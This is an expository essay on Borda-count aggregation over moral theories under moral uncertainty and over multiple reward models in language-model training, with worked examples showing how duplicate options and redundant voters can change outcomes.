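# Duplicate Options and Redundant Theories in Borda Voting over Moral Theories and Reward Models

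## How moral theories and reward models can vote

Under the Borda rule, every voter ranks all the candidates, each candidate gets points for its place in each ranking, and the candidate with the most points wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) recounts that Jean-Charles de Borda, for whom the rule is named, introduced or reintroduced it in the eighteenth century. In two recent uses, the voters are not people. A person unsure which moral theory is right can treat the theories as voters and the available acts as candidates. Developers training a language model can treat several scoring models as voters and a batch of possible answers as candidates. In both uses, the result can depend on how many near-copies of a candidate or a voter are included, which is an old problem with the rule.

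"Option" is the general word here for anything the voters rank, whether an act or an answer, and "voter" for whatever supplies a ranking.

### Moral uncertainty

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still not know what to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal in a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but is morally uncertain, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. She might think it 60 per cent likely that a demanding theory is right and 40 per cent likely that a more permissive one is. These degrees of belief are called credences, and because they are probabilities spread over rival theories, they sum to 1.

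An obvious way to act on credences in moral theories is to weigh acts as a sensible gambler weighs bets. For each act, we take the strength of the reasons for it on each theory (called choice-worthiness in the literature), multiply it by our credence in that theory, and add up the results. We then choose the act with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues accept this method as the default, but it requires two things that moral theories do not always provide.

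One is a size for the gaps between options. On Kant's ethics, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. But they think it makes no sense to ask, even roughly, whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help. A theory like this is merely ordinal. It ranks options but gives no sizes for the gaps between them, so there is nothing to multiply by a credence.

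The other requirement is a common scale. Even if two theories both have gap sizes, there may be no way to determine how many units of one equal a unit of the other. Utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, both make saving two similar people twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues show that the value of saving one more person still can't fix the exchange rate between them. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its years. A drug that gives nine more years to a sixteen-year-old is then worth 25 − 16 = 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 unit to the prioritarian. Given to someone of sixty-four, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17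 in the second (MacAskill and colleagues round it to 18), and there is no better reason to use one rate than the other.

Voting requires only rankings, without gap sizes or a common scale, so MacAskill turned to it in a 2014 doctoral thesis, a 2016 article and then the book. The method treats each theory as a voter whose ballot is weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. The agent fills in each ballot from what the theory implies about the options, so the tactical voting that worries designers of real elections does not arise.

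MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule only for merely ordinal theories. When theories have gap sizes but no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues object that Borda discards the gap sizes. They prefer to rescale the theories so that each one's scores have the same variance.

### The Borda score

For one theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The total for an option *a* weights each theory *i* by its credence *c*ᵢ:

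S(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ × (options below a on theory i − options above a on theory i)

Many textbooks score an option by counting only the options ranked below it. Subtracting the number ranked above it matters when a ranking contains ties. Suppose a theory ranks A first and B and C tied for second. Counting only the options below gives scores of 2, 0 and 0, which total 2, whereas a ranking without ties gives 2, 1 and 0, which total 3. The first theory would then have less voting power just because its ranking contains a tie. With the subtraction, the scores are +2, −1 and −1 with the tie and +2, 0 and −2 without it, and both sets sum to zero.

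MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with a case they call Judge. Julia, a judge, is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent, but if she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can find him guilty (A), call for a retrial (B), which would make a riot much less likely, or find him innocent (C). She has some credence in each of three moral theories.

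| Theory | Credence | Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | A, B, C | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| A form of common-sense morality | 0.34 | B, C, A | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| A deontological theory (one of duties and rules) | 0.31 | C, B, A | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | | −0.60 | +0.68 | −0.08 |

The retrial wins the Borda vote. If Julia instead acted on the single most probable theory, she would convict a man she believes innocent, even though her credence in that theory is only one point higher than in the next and two theories rank conviction last. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the retrial because it is almost as likely as conviction to be the best option and is certain to be at least second best.

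The same totals can be computed from head-to-head contests. The majority margin M(X,Y) is the weight of the voters preferring X to Y minus the weight preferring Y to X. For a single theory, "options below minus options above" adds one point for every rival the option beats and subtracts one for every rival that beats it. For each rival, the weighted sum of these points across theories is the option's majority margin against that rival, so S(a) is the sum of *a*'s majority margins against all the other options. In Judge, M(B,A) is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and M(B,C) is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, which add up to B's score of 0.68.

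Many voting rules would elect B in the Judge case, since it beats both rivals head to head, so the case does not by itself single out Borda. MacAskill and colleagues favor Borda because it satisfies a condition they call Updating Consistency, which requires that raising one's credence in a theory never make the outcome worse according to that theory. They use a proof from the economist Hervé Moulin to show that every rule that always elects an option which beats all the others head to head violates this condition in some case.

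### Reward models and how to combine them

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people, or another language model, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the network until the preferred responses tend to get higher scores. The reward model then scores responses from the language model being trained, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) notes that a network trained on many people's pooled comparisons already ranks responses by Borda score under certain conditions, but the voters in that case are the people.

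A single reward score has to cover everything that makes a response good. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) instead trained a separate model, or principle reward model, for each of several principles, such as helpfulness, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness. To produce the training data for each principle, a language model generated pairs of responses, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which response in each pair did better on that principle, regardless of its other merits.

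*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the dominant practical method for combining several scores into one. A weighted sum brings back the problem of finding a common scale. In one task from *SAW* (2026), the score for correct format is either 0 or 1, while the score for correct content runs from −3 to 3. The baseline, an equal-weight sum, therefore lets content move the total six times as far as format, even though nobody decided that content matters six times as much.

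The sizes of the gaps between a reward model's scores may also be meaningless, as in Kant's ethics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that only the order of the scores is trustworthy, since training uses only judgments of which response is better, and that a gap of 0.6 might reflect a real difference in quality between some responses and none between others. The training method in *GOPO* (2026) accordingly replaces a single reward model's scores with ranks within a batch of sampled responses.

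When there is more than one scorer, their ranks can be added together. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), which describes training a model to control robots and talking toys, does this with a panel of judges. The model produces eight responses to each prompt, and every judge ranks all eight, with ties allowed. The training program converts each rank to a score from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the judge's weight, and adds the weighted scores for each response. The weights sum to 1. The paper's stated reason for using ranks is that the judges' scores then don't need to share an absolute scale, which is also MacAskill's reason.

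This is a weighted Borda count on a slightly different scale. If a judge gives a response rank r in a batch of K (1 being best, and tied responses sharing their average rank), the response's Borda score from that judge is K + 1 − 2r. The score in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* is (K − r)/(K − 1), which equals one half plus the Borda score divided by 2(K − 1). With eight responses, +7 becomes 1 and −7 becomes 0, and the order of the totals is the same on either scale. The judges in that system all apply the same mixed list of criteria, and their ranking normally supplies only 30 per cent of the reward before adjustments for format and length. Replacing the judges with principle reward models like Williams's would make the sum a Borda vote among principles.

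### How far the two cases correspond

| Moral uncertainty | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Principle reward model |
| Act open to the agent | Response sampled for a prompt |
| The theory's ranking of acts | The order of the model's scores |
| Credence in the theory | Mixing weight of the reward model |
| Act with the highest total | Response that training favours most |

Researchers have drawn this correspondence in work on both moral uncertainty and language models. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents on small grid-world versions of the trolley problem, replacing the usual reward function with a theory's choice-worthiness function. They too used voting because they lacked a common scale, though they chose schemes other than Borda. In work on language models, Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a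 voter that compares responses.

A list of principles does not settle how to count the votes. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models judge pairs of responses against each principle on a list, and then combined the verdicts in different ways. A plain majority vote, which counts all applicable principles equally, agreed with a language model that read the whole list and decided for itself only 73 per cent of the time. (With just two options and equal weights, the Borda rule and majority vote come to the same thing.)

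The correspondence between moral theories and reward models is weakest in their weights. Credences measure belief in rival theories, which, as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, suggests that only one of them may be true. An agent who gives credence to a new theory has to believe the others less. Honesty and helpfulness are not rivals in this sense, since a developer can want both, and calling something a principle does not determine how much weight it should get. Very often each principle on a list gets an equal vote. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes this practice for rubrics, the checklists that many developers now use to grade responses, where each of K criteria has weight 1/K. These weights also sum to 1, as credences do, but the share going to a value depends on how many items happen to describe it, and *Not All Criteria Matter* warns that overlapping criteria give repeated credit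 to the same property.

Equal votes are common but not universal. Williams tested both a plain average and weights fitted to a dataset of human preferences. The fitted weight for sycophancy was negative, which a credence cannot be.

### Duplicate options and redundant voters

A duplicate option, or clone, is an added option that every voter ranks next to, or level with, an existing one. For example, friends choosing a film may list both the 7.00 and the 7.15 showing of the same film. Each of them will rank the two showings side by side, whatever they think of the film, so the later showing is a clone. Other such pairs might be a retrial in March and a retrial in April in Judge, or two responses that differ by a comma in a batch of eight samples. Option individuation is the question of whether to count such a pair as one option or two.

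A redundant voter is an added voter whose rankings largely repeat those of a voter already counted. For example, if a couple buying a car consults three magazines, and two of them print the same road test by the same reviewer, the couple counts that reviewer's opinion twice, even though each car is listed only once. Among moral theories, the redundant voter might be one of two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in cases the agent will never face. Whether these versions are one theory or two is the question of theory individuation.

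*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tests whether a rubric criterion is redundant by asking whether removing it would change what the rubric evaluates, apart from how points are allocated. A criterion can depend on another without being redundant. For example, code must compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks measure different things. This definition of redundancy is based on what the criteria mean, whereas a Borda count uses only rankings. A model trained on honesty and a model trained on factuality have different principles, but if they rank nearly every batch of responses alike, the second is redundant as a voter.

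In a table with a row for each voter and a column for each option, such as the one for Judge, a duplicate option adds a column and a redundant voter adds a row. In the formula for S(a), the extra column changes the counts inside the brackets for every voter who is not indifferent between the duplicate and *a*. The extra row leaves those counts unchanged but adds a term to the sum, and that term needs a weight. A measure over options gives each option a size, so that splitting an option splits its size. It therefore affects the columns but not the weights of the rows.

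## Worked cases: adding a duplicate option

### A switch that turns two ways

The philosopher Graham Oddie gave MacAskill and colleagues an example in which a duplicate option changes the winner of a Borda vote. Sophie sees a runaway train heading towards five people working on the track. She can do nothing (A). She can flick a switch (B), which sends the train down another track, where it will kill one person. Or she can push a large man onto the track (C), which will kill him but stop the train. She has some credence in each of three theories.

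| Theory | Credence (%) | Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40 | B, C, A | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Simple Kantianism | 30 | A, then B and C level | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30 | A, B, C | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Weighted total | 100 | | 40 | 50 | −90 |

Flicking the switch wins by 50 to 40. (The credences here are percentages, so a score of 40 would be 0.40 on the scale used for Judge.)

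Now suppose the switch can move left or right, and either movement sends the train down the same side track. All three theories rank the two flicks equally. Doing nothing now has three options below it on each Kantian theory and three above it on utilitarianism, so its score rises to 90 + 90 − 120 = 60. Each flick still scores 50, because equally ranked options don't count as above or below each other. Pushing falls to −160. Doing nothing therefore wins, and five people die instead of one.

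MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre. Sophie would have to find out whether the switch moves both ways, and then decide whether the two movements count as one option or two, although neither question affects who lives.

The example does not settle which verdict is right. Doing nothing beats each of the other options head to head, by 60 to 40, so someone who trusts majority contests could say that the second vote corrected the first. The objection to Borda voting is that adding a duplicate option changed the verdict.

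### What each copy adds

Since an option's Borda score is the sum of its majority margins, an extra option simply adds one more margin to everyone's sum. If every voter ranks the copy level with the original X, then any option Y has the same margin against the copy as against X:

new S(Y) = S(Y) + M(Y,X)

The score of X stays the same, because M(X,X) is zero. In Sophie's case, M(A,B) is 60 − 40 = 20, so duplicating B raises the score of doing nothing from 40 to 60. M(C,B) is −70, so the score of pushing falls from −90 to −160.

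Adding *k* tied copies of X raises Y's score relative to X's by *k* × M(Y,X). If X leads Y by L points, Y overtakes X once *k* × M(Y,X) is greater than L. Flicking leads by 10 points, and each copy shifts the difference by 20 points against it, so one copy is enough. If Y does not beat X head to head, no number of tied copies of X will put Y ahead.

The same rule gives the result of splitting any of Sophie's options in two:

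| Option that comes in two versions | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | −90 | Flicking |
| Doing nothing | 40 | 30 | −110 | Doing nothing |
| Flicking | 60 | 50 | −160 | Doing nothing |
| Pushing | 60 | 120 | −90 | Flicking |

Doing nothing wins if Sophie splits either doing nothing or flicking into two options. Either split adds another contest between doing nothing and flicking, which doing nothing wins by 60 to 40. Adding a second way of pushing helps flicking instead, because flicking beats pushing by a much larger margin than doing nothing does.

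More generally, flicking beats doing nothing only if the number of ways of pushing is more than two-fifths of the total number of ways of flicking or doing nothing. With one way of doing each, flicking wins, because 1 is more than two-fifths of 2, or 0.8. But Sophie could do nothing by standing still, sitting down or walking away, and there is no obvious place to stop counting. Multiplying the number of versions of all three options by the same factor would leave the order unchanged, so the problem arises only when options are split unevenly. MacAskill and colleagues propose to prevent it with a measure over options, which divides an option's size among its versions.

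### A copy that everyone ranks slightly lower

A tied copy helps the options that beat the original. A copy that every voter ranks just below the original helps the original instead.

Suppose voters with 60 per cent of the weight prefer A to B and the other 40 per cent prefer B to A. A wins with a Borda score of 20 to B's −20. Then someone adds B2, a slightly worse version of B, and every voter ranks it directly below B.

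| Weight (%) | Ranking | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, B2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 40 | B, B2, A | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 40 | 80 | −120 |

B now wins by 80 to 40, although 60 per cent still prefer A to B and nobody ranks B2 first.

A gains 20 points from its contest with B2, the same as it would from a tied copy of B. B would gain nothing from a tied copy, but here it gains 100 points because every voter prefers it to B2. Since 100 is the largest possible margin, no rival can gain more from the copy than B does.

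Adding enough inferior copies of B can reverse any majority for A short of unanimity. If a share *p* of the weight prefers A, B wins once the number of copies exceeds (2*p* − 1)/(1 − *p*). One copy reverses a 60 per cent majority, nine reverse a 90 per cent majority, and 99 reverse a 99 per cent majority. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) gives a simpler sufficient condition, which is that B and its copies together number at least one divided by the minority's share. For a minority of 10 per cent, that means ten versions, or nine copies.

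A small change in how theories rank a copy can determine whether it hurts or helps the original. Suppose that sophisticated Kantianism, which has 30 per cent credence, ranks flicking right just below flicking left, perhaps because flicking right would also scratch the paint, while the other two theories still rank the two flicks equally. Flicking left then gains 30 points from its contest with flicking right, and doing nothing gains 20, as before. Flicking left now wins by 80 to 60, which restores the original verdict, whereas doing nothing won by 60 to 50 when all three theories ranked the flicks equally. Flicking left wins as long as theories that together have more than 10 per cent of the credence rank flicking right below it and none rank flicking right above it.

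If the voters disagree about which version is better, and the two sides have equal weight, the margin between the versions is zero and the copy has the same effect as a tied one. This matters for reward models because they rarely give two responses exactly equal scores. When two sampled responses are nearly identical, the effect on a Borda count depends on whether the models score the same one slightly higher.

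### Rescaling by variance or by range

Duplicate options can disturb variance rescaling as well as rank counting. MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance rescaling for theories that specify the sizes of the gaps between options. It adds up the theories' rescaled scores, weighted by credence in each theory. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the effect of duplicates with four options and two theories, T1 and T2.

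| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54, so neither needs rescaling. If D turns out to be two options with the same scores, the variance rises to 59.2 for T1 and 66.2 for T2. Equalizing the variances again shrinks the gaps between T2's scores relative to T1's, so T2 has less influence than before.

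MacAskill and colleagues go no further than the variances, but their figures are enough to show that splitting D can change the winner. With a credence of 39 per cent in T1 and 61 per cent in T2, D wins the four-option case with 13.42 to A's 13.12. After the split, rescaling T2 to match T1's new variance gives A 12.79 and each version of D 12.69, so A wins.

This is the same kind of fault as Borda's, but it is much milder in this example. One extra copy of D changes the winner only if the credence in T1 is between about 38.7 and 40 per cent. However many copies are added, the lower limit never falls below about 37 per cent. Slight differences between copies also matter less than under Borda, where even the smallest difference counts as a full place in the ranking. A small change in a score changes the variance only slightly, so a marginally worse copy has almost the same effect as a tied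 one.

Range normalisation, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, avoids the problem. It rescales every theory to have the same distance between its best and worst options. In the example that distance is 18 on both theories, and it is still 18 after D splits, because duplicating a score of 0 or 22 doesn't change the highest or lowest score.

Range normalisation gives too much power to theories that sort nearly all acts into two classes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, imagine someone with 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. The lower limit is ten billion lives of agony. If the two theories have the same range over all the options the person might ever face, a single lie is as bad under the ban as those ten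 billion lives are under utilitarianism. The person must therefore not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their own family, and this would still be true if their credence in the ban were 0.000001 per cent.

### What a third option can reveal

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that it is generally not a fault for the choice between two options to depend on a third. In one of his examples, 45 per cent of voters prefer x to y, and the other 55 per cent rank y first, x second and z last. If the 45 per cent rank z between x and y, x wins the Borda count by 90 to 20 (converting Maskin's points to the scale used here). If they rank z last, y wins by 110 to 90. The winner changes even though no voter has reversed their preference between x and y, and z has no chance of winning in either case.

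Maskin's defence is that the position of z is evidence about how strongly people prefer x to y. Suppose a voter's values for the three options are 10, 6 and 1, in some unknown order. The gap between x and y is 9 if z lies between them, 4 if z is at the bottom, and 5 if z is at the top. Whatever the three values are, the gap is largest when z is in the middle. An observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options has no reason to expect one order more than another, so the gap they expect is also larger when z is in the middle.

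Maskin's argument depends on the observer's ignorance, so it fails when the observer knows that an option is a duplicate. In the 60/40 case, the 40 per cent who prefer B rank B2 between B and A, and the rest rank it below both. Maskin's reasoning would suggest that the 40 per cent have the stronger preference. But anyone who knows that B2 is a slightly worse version of B can work out its place on each ballot from the voter's ranking of A and B alone. Its position therefore gives no information about how strongly any voter prefers one to the other.

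Nehring similarly distinguishes two situations. In the first, one option is the same as another except that a few pennies are thrown away, and he sees no argument for letting it change the result. In the second, nothing is known about the options except their labels and the voters' rankings, so if A does better than B against several other options, that might be some reason to think better of A. Nehring finds it hard to say how quickly that reason should grow with the number of such options, but the Borda rule lets it outweigh any majority. Sophie is in the first situation because she can see that the two flicks are alike, while a training program that adds up ranks without comparing the text of the responses is in the second.

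Maskin's defence also treats rankings as clues to the strength of preferences, so it fits less well when Borda is applied to merely ordinal theories, which have no preference strengths. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the rule for these theories, so they would need something closer to Nehring's version, which counts the results against a third option as evidence in their own right, without taking them as signs of how large the gaps between options are.

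### When the missing option is not a duplicate

Removing an option can change a Borda result even when no two options are alike. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues call Hiring Decision, a manager named Jason has three applicants for a job. A is a single mother with no other job prospects. B is a recent graduate from a privileged background and is the best qualified. C is a young black man from a poor background with other job options. Jason divides his credence among three views about what matters.

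| View | Credence (%) | Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of virtue theory | 30 | A, B, C | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| A form of non-consequentialism | 30 | B, C, A | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| A form of consequentialism | 40 | C, A, B | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Weighted total | 100 | | 0 | −20 | 20 |

C wins and B comes last. If A then withdraws, B gets the job, because the two views that rank B above C together have 60 per cent of the credence.

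This violates Contraction Consistency, which requires that removing losing options not change the winners. The case involves no duplicates, since for each pair of Jason's applicants, one of the views ranks the third applicant between them.

In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, Muehlhauser asked MacAskill how Arrow's impossibility theorem bears on the Borda rule. The theorem shows that no voting system can have all of several highly desirable properties. MacAskill replied that any system with the more essential ones must violate Contraction Consistency, and he used an ice cream example to explain that condition's appeal. Someone prefers blueberry to strawberry, learns that the restaurant also has chocolate, and switches to strawberry without changing their view of either flavour. Such a person might have reason to spend money finding out whether the restaurant has a flavour they know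 they will not order. Sophie is in much the same position if she has to find out whether her switch moves both ways.

In the book, MacAskill and colleagues say they are unsure how serious the violation is, but they answer two arguments for the condition. The first is that an agent who violates it might accept a series of trades, each attractive at the time, that leaves the agent worse off than at the start. They doubt that this follows and cite recent work arguing that such agents can avoid this outcome. The second is that violations encourage tactical voting, which they say is not a danger when the voters are theories.

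The violation disappears if the agent scores each option against every conceivable option instead of only those available. MacAskill and colleagues call this the Broad version of the rule and tentatively prefer the Narrow one, partly because nobody could work out the Broad scores. MacAskill gave Muehlhauser a further reason. The Broad rule can choose B over A even when an agent has 99 per cent credence in a theory that prefers A and 1 per cent in one that prefers B, although A seems the obvious choice. This can happen if A and B are close together in the first theory's ranking of all conceivable options and very far apart in the second's. When rescaling theories that have gap sizes, however, MacAskill and Ord favour the Broad approach in their article with Cotton-Barratt, because rescaling within each decision can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

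Hiring Decision also gives little reason to reject Borda in particular. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Whichever applicant a rule selects, another beats that applicant head to head. If the remaining applicant then withdraws, any rule that follows the majority between two options has to switch to the head-to-head winner. By contrast, a voting rule does not have to be sensitive to duplicates. As MacAskill told Muehlhauser, the Schulze method, which also uses head-to-head contests, ignores clones without needing a measure over options.

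## Worked cases: splitting or repeating a moral theory

### Following the most credible theory

The problem of how to count theories first arose for a simpler rule than Borda's, My Favourite Theory, which Edward Gracely proposed in 1996. Under this rule, an agent follows the moral theory she finds most credible and ignores the rest. Gustafsson observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that many people already seem to live this way. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory requires.

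MacAskill and colleagues object to My Favourite Theory with a case in which someone can kill one person to save ten. She has 60 per cent credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, which favours the killing, and 40 per cent in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it. My Favourite Theory requires her to kill. She then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and she gives each 30 per cent. Both forms favour the killing, so she is as confident as before that killing is right. But the non-consequentialist theory is now her most credible theory, and the rule therefore requires her to refrain.

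Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, answered that two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If the two forms of utilitarianism differ only in cases she is certain never to meet, they count as one theory with 60 per cent credence, so the killing goes ahead.

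The certainty requirement is strict. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of facing a case where the two forms differ, they count as two theories, and she follows non-consequentialism today.

The criterion also leaves most people with very little credence in any one theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who must choose between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. She is almost certain of prioritarianism but doesn't know exactly how much extra weight the worse off should get, so she has 1 per cent credence in each of 98 versions of it and 2 per cent in utilitarianism. The 98 versions all favour the equal distribution here and disagree only in rare cases. Under My Favourite Theory, Tracy should still follow utilitarianism, which she thinks is 98 per cent likely to be wrong.

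Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives a similar example with 99 per cent credence in commonsense morality and 1 per cent in classical utilitarianism. Someone who accepts commonsense morality may still wonder how wrong it is to break a promise, or whether she owes her children twice or five times as much as she owes strangers. After she divides her credence among the possible answers, no complete version of commonsense morality has even 1 per cent. Classical utilitarianism leaves no such questions open, so it keeps its full 1 per cent and wins.

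Gustafsson replies that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact shape of the prioritarian curve, may be justified because arbitrariness is a fault in a moral theory. But Tracy's 98 per cent credence in prioritarianism already takes its faults into account. If she thought the arbitrariness counted against it, she should have lowered her credence accordingly, and My Favourite Theory would penalise prioritarianism a second time for the same fault.

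### Grouping theories, or counting options instead

Gustafsson also argues that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that the 98 prioritarianisms belong together. If they do, there is a correct way to individuate theories after all, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it.

Tarsney describes a method that groups theories into comparability classes, which are sets of theories whose own claims let an agent place them on a common scale. The agent finds the class in which she has most credence and maximises expected choice-worthiness within it. If the versions of commonsense morality are comparable because they agree about so many cases, their class could have the full 99 per cent of her credence.

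MacAskill and colleagues attribute a proposal of this kind to unpublished work by Gustafsson. They reply that it fails if none of Tracy's theories are comparable, because each theory is then its own class and utilitarianism wins again with 2 per cent.

Their argument about exchange rates suggests that this could happen. Suppose one prioritarian values a life at the square root of its years and another at the cube root. If we set the exchange rate so that both give equal value to nine extra years for a sixteen-year-old, one cube-root unit equals about 2.5 square-root units. If we use nine extra years for a sixty-four-year-old instead, it equals about 3.0. Tarsney could answer that the two versions have enough else in common to fix a rate, but then the grouping depends on whether that argument succeeds.

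Grouping theories can also let a small amount of credence change the outcome. Tarsney allows an agent to compare two theories indirectly, through another theory that overlaps with both. Suppose she has 40 per cent credence in Kantianism, 35 per cent in a theory that values only pleasure and 25 per cent in one that values only beauty, and no two of these theories are comparable. Kantianism wins. If she moves one percentage point of credence from the beauty theory to a theory that values both pleasure and beauty, the three non-Kantian theories form a single class with 60 per cent, and Kantianism loses.

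Gustafsson thinks the objection might instead rest on My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible. This rule handles both cases in the book. The killing is 60 per cent likely to be permissible whether utilitarianism comes in one form or two, and Tracy's equal distribution is 98 per cent likely to be permissible.

However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, My Favourite Option depends on how the agent individuates options. Suppose theories with 60 per cent of the credence favour X and the rest favour Y. If X comes in two versions, and theories with 30 per cent of the credence slightly prefer each, Y wins with 40 per cent. My Favourite Theory has the same problem, with the same numbers, when a theory is split instead of an option.

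Gustafsson objects that My Favourite Option can produce circular preferences, which expose an agent to a losing series of trades. The same objection applies to Borda, because it also follows the majority of the credence when choosing between two options. MacAskill and colleagues offer a defence that relies on work by Arif Ahmed, but Gustafsson thinks a very minimal form of backward induction (reasoning back from the last choice to the first) defeats it.

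Gustafsson eventually gave up My Favourite Theory for a reason other than individuation. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new paper will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60 per cent, but not which one. She will then choose between a risky act, worth 5 on the theory that has gained credence and 1 on the other, and a safe act worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the risky act whichever theory gains. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper will raise her credence in it, so on that theory, always taking the risky act has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the safe act has a value of 4 on both theories. Gustafsson extends the argument to Borda, which makes the same choices here because the theory with 60 per cent credence decides the vote.

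### Splitting a theory under Borda

Borda does avoid the trouble with individuation, provided that the versions of a theory share the credence that the theory had before. Suppose a theory has credence *c* and gives option *a* a Borda score of *s*(*a*). Replace it with two exact copies whose credences, *c*₁ and *c*₂, add up to *c*. Their joint contribution to *a*'s total is

*c*₁*s*(*a*) + *c*₂*s*(*a*) = (*c*₁ + *c*₂)*s*(*a*) = *c* × *s*(*a*)

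which is what the original theory contributed. The same goes for every option and for any number of copies. In the case of killing one to save ten, killing scores 60 − 40 = 20 before the split and 30 + 30 − 40 = 20 after it. Tracy's equal distribution scores 98 − 2 = 96 however finely she divides prioritarianism.

Other rules have this property too. Majority margins depend only on the total weight on each ranking, so any rule that uses only the margins gives the same result after the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, prove it for a method that treats moral theories as parties to a negotiation. For each option, they take each theory's gain over a fallback position, raise it to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, and multiply the results. The option with the largest product wins. Splitting a theory makes no difference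 because *x*^α × *x*^β = *x*^(α+β). Taking logarithms turns the product into a credence-weighted sum, so the proof is essentially the same as the one for Borda. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the property clone independence, but their clones are copies of a theory, and a rule such as Borda can have this property while being very sensitive to copies of an option.

Two versions of a theory seldom match exactly. If an agent moves a share *d* of her credence from one version to another, each option's total changes by *d* times the difference between its scores on the two rankings. Swapping two neighbouring options changes each of their scores by 2, and breaking a tie between two options changes each score by 1. With *n* options, scores range from −(*n* − 1) to *n* − 1, so an option's total can change by at most 2(*n* − 1)*d*, and its lead over another option by at most 4(*n* − 1)*d*. With eight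 options and 1 per cent of the credence, a lead can change by at most 0.28, even if the new version reverses the entire ranking. If the new version only swaps two neighbours, the lead of one over the other changes by 0.04.

In Sophie's trolley case, the scores change gradually as she shifts credence between two kinds of Kantianism. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 60 per cent in Kantianism, and only the sophisticated kind of Kantianism ranks flicking the switch above pushing the man. If all 60 percentage points go to the sophisticated kind, flicking beats doing nothing by 80 to 40. Each percentage point she moves to simple Kantianism lowers the score for flicking by one and doesn't affect the score for doing nothing. An even split gives the familiar 50 to 40, and flicking stays ahead until simple Kantianism has 40 of the 60 percentage points. The result depends on how confident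 Sophie is in each kind, not on her merely noticing that there are two.

### One vote for every theory on the list

The problem returns when a new theory adds extra weight. Suppose Sophie gives utilitarianism and sophisticated Kantianism an equal vote, then adds simple Kantianism to her list.

| Weights | Doing nothing | Flicking | Pushing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism 1/2, sophisticated Kantianism 1/2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Flicking |
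| Utilitarianism 1/2, sophisticated Kantianism 1/4, simple Kantianism 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | −3/4 | Flicking |
| Utilitarianism 1/3, sophisticated Kantianism 1/3, simple Kantianism 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1 | Doing nothing |
| Utilitarianism 1/3, sophisticated Kantianism 1/3, an exact copy of it 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 | Tie |

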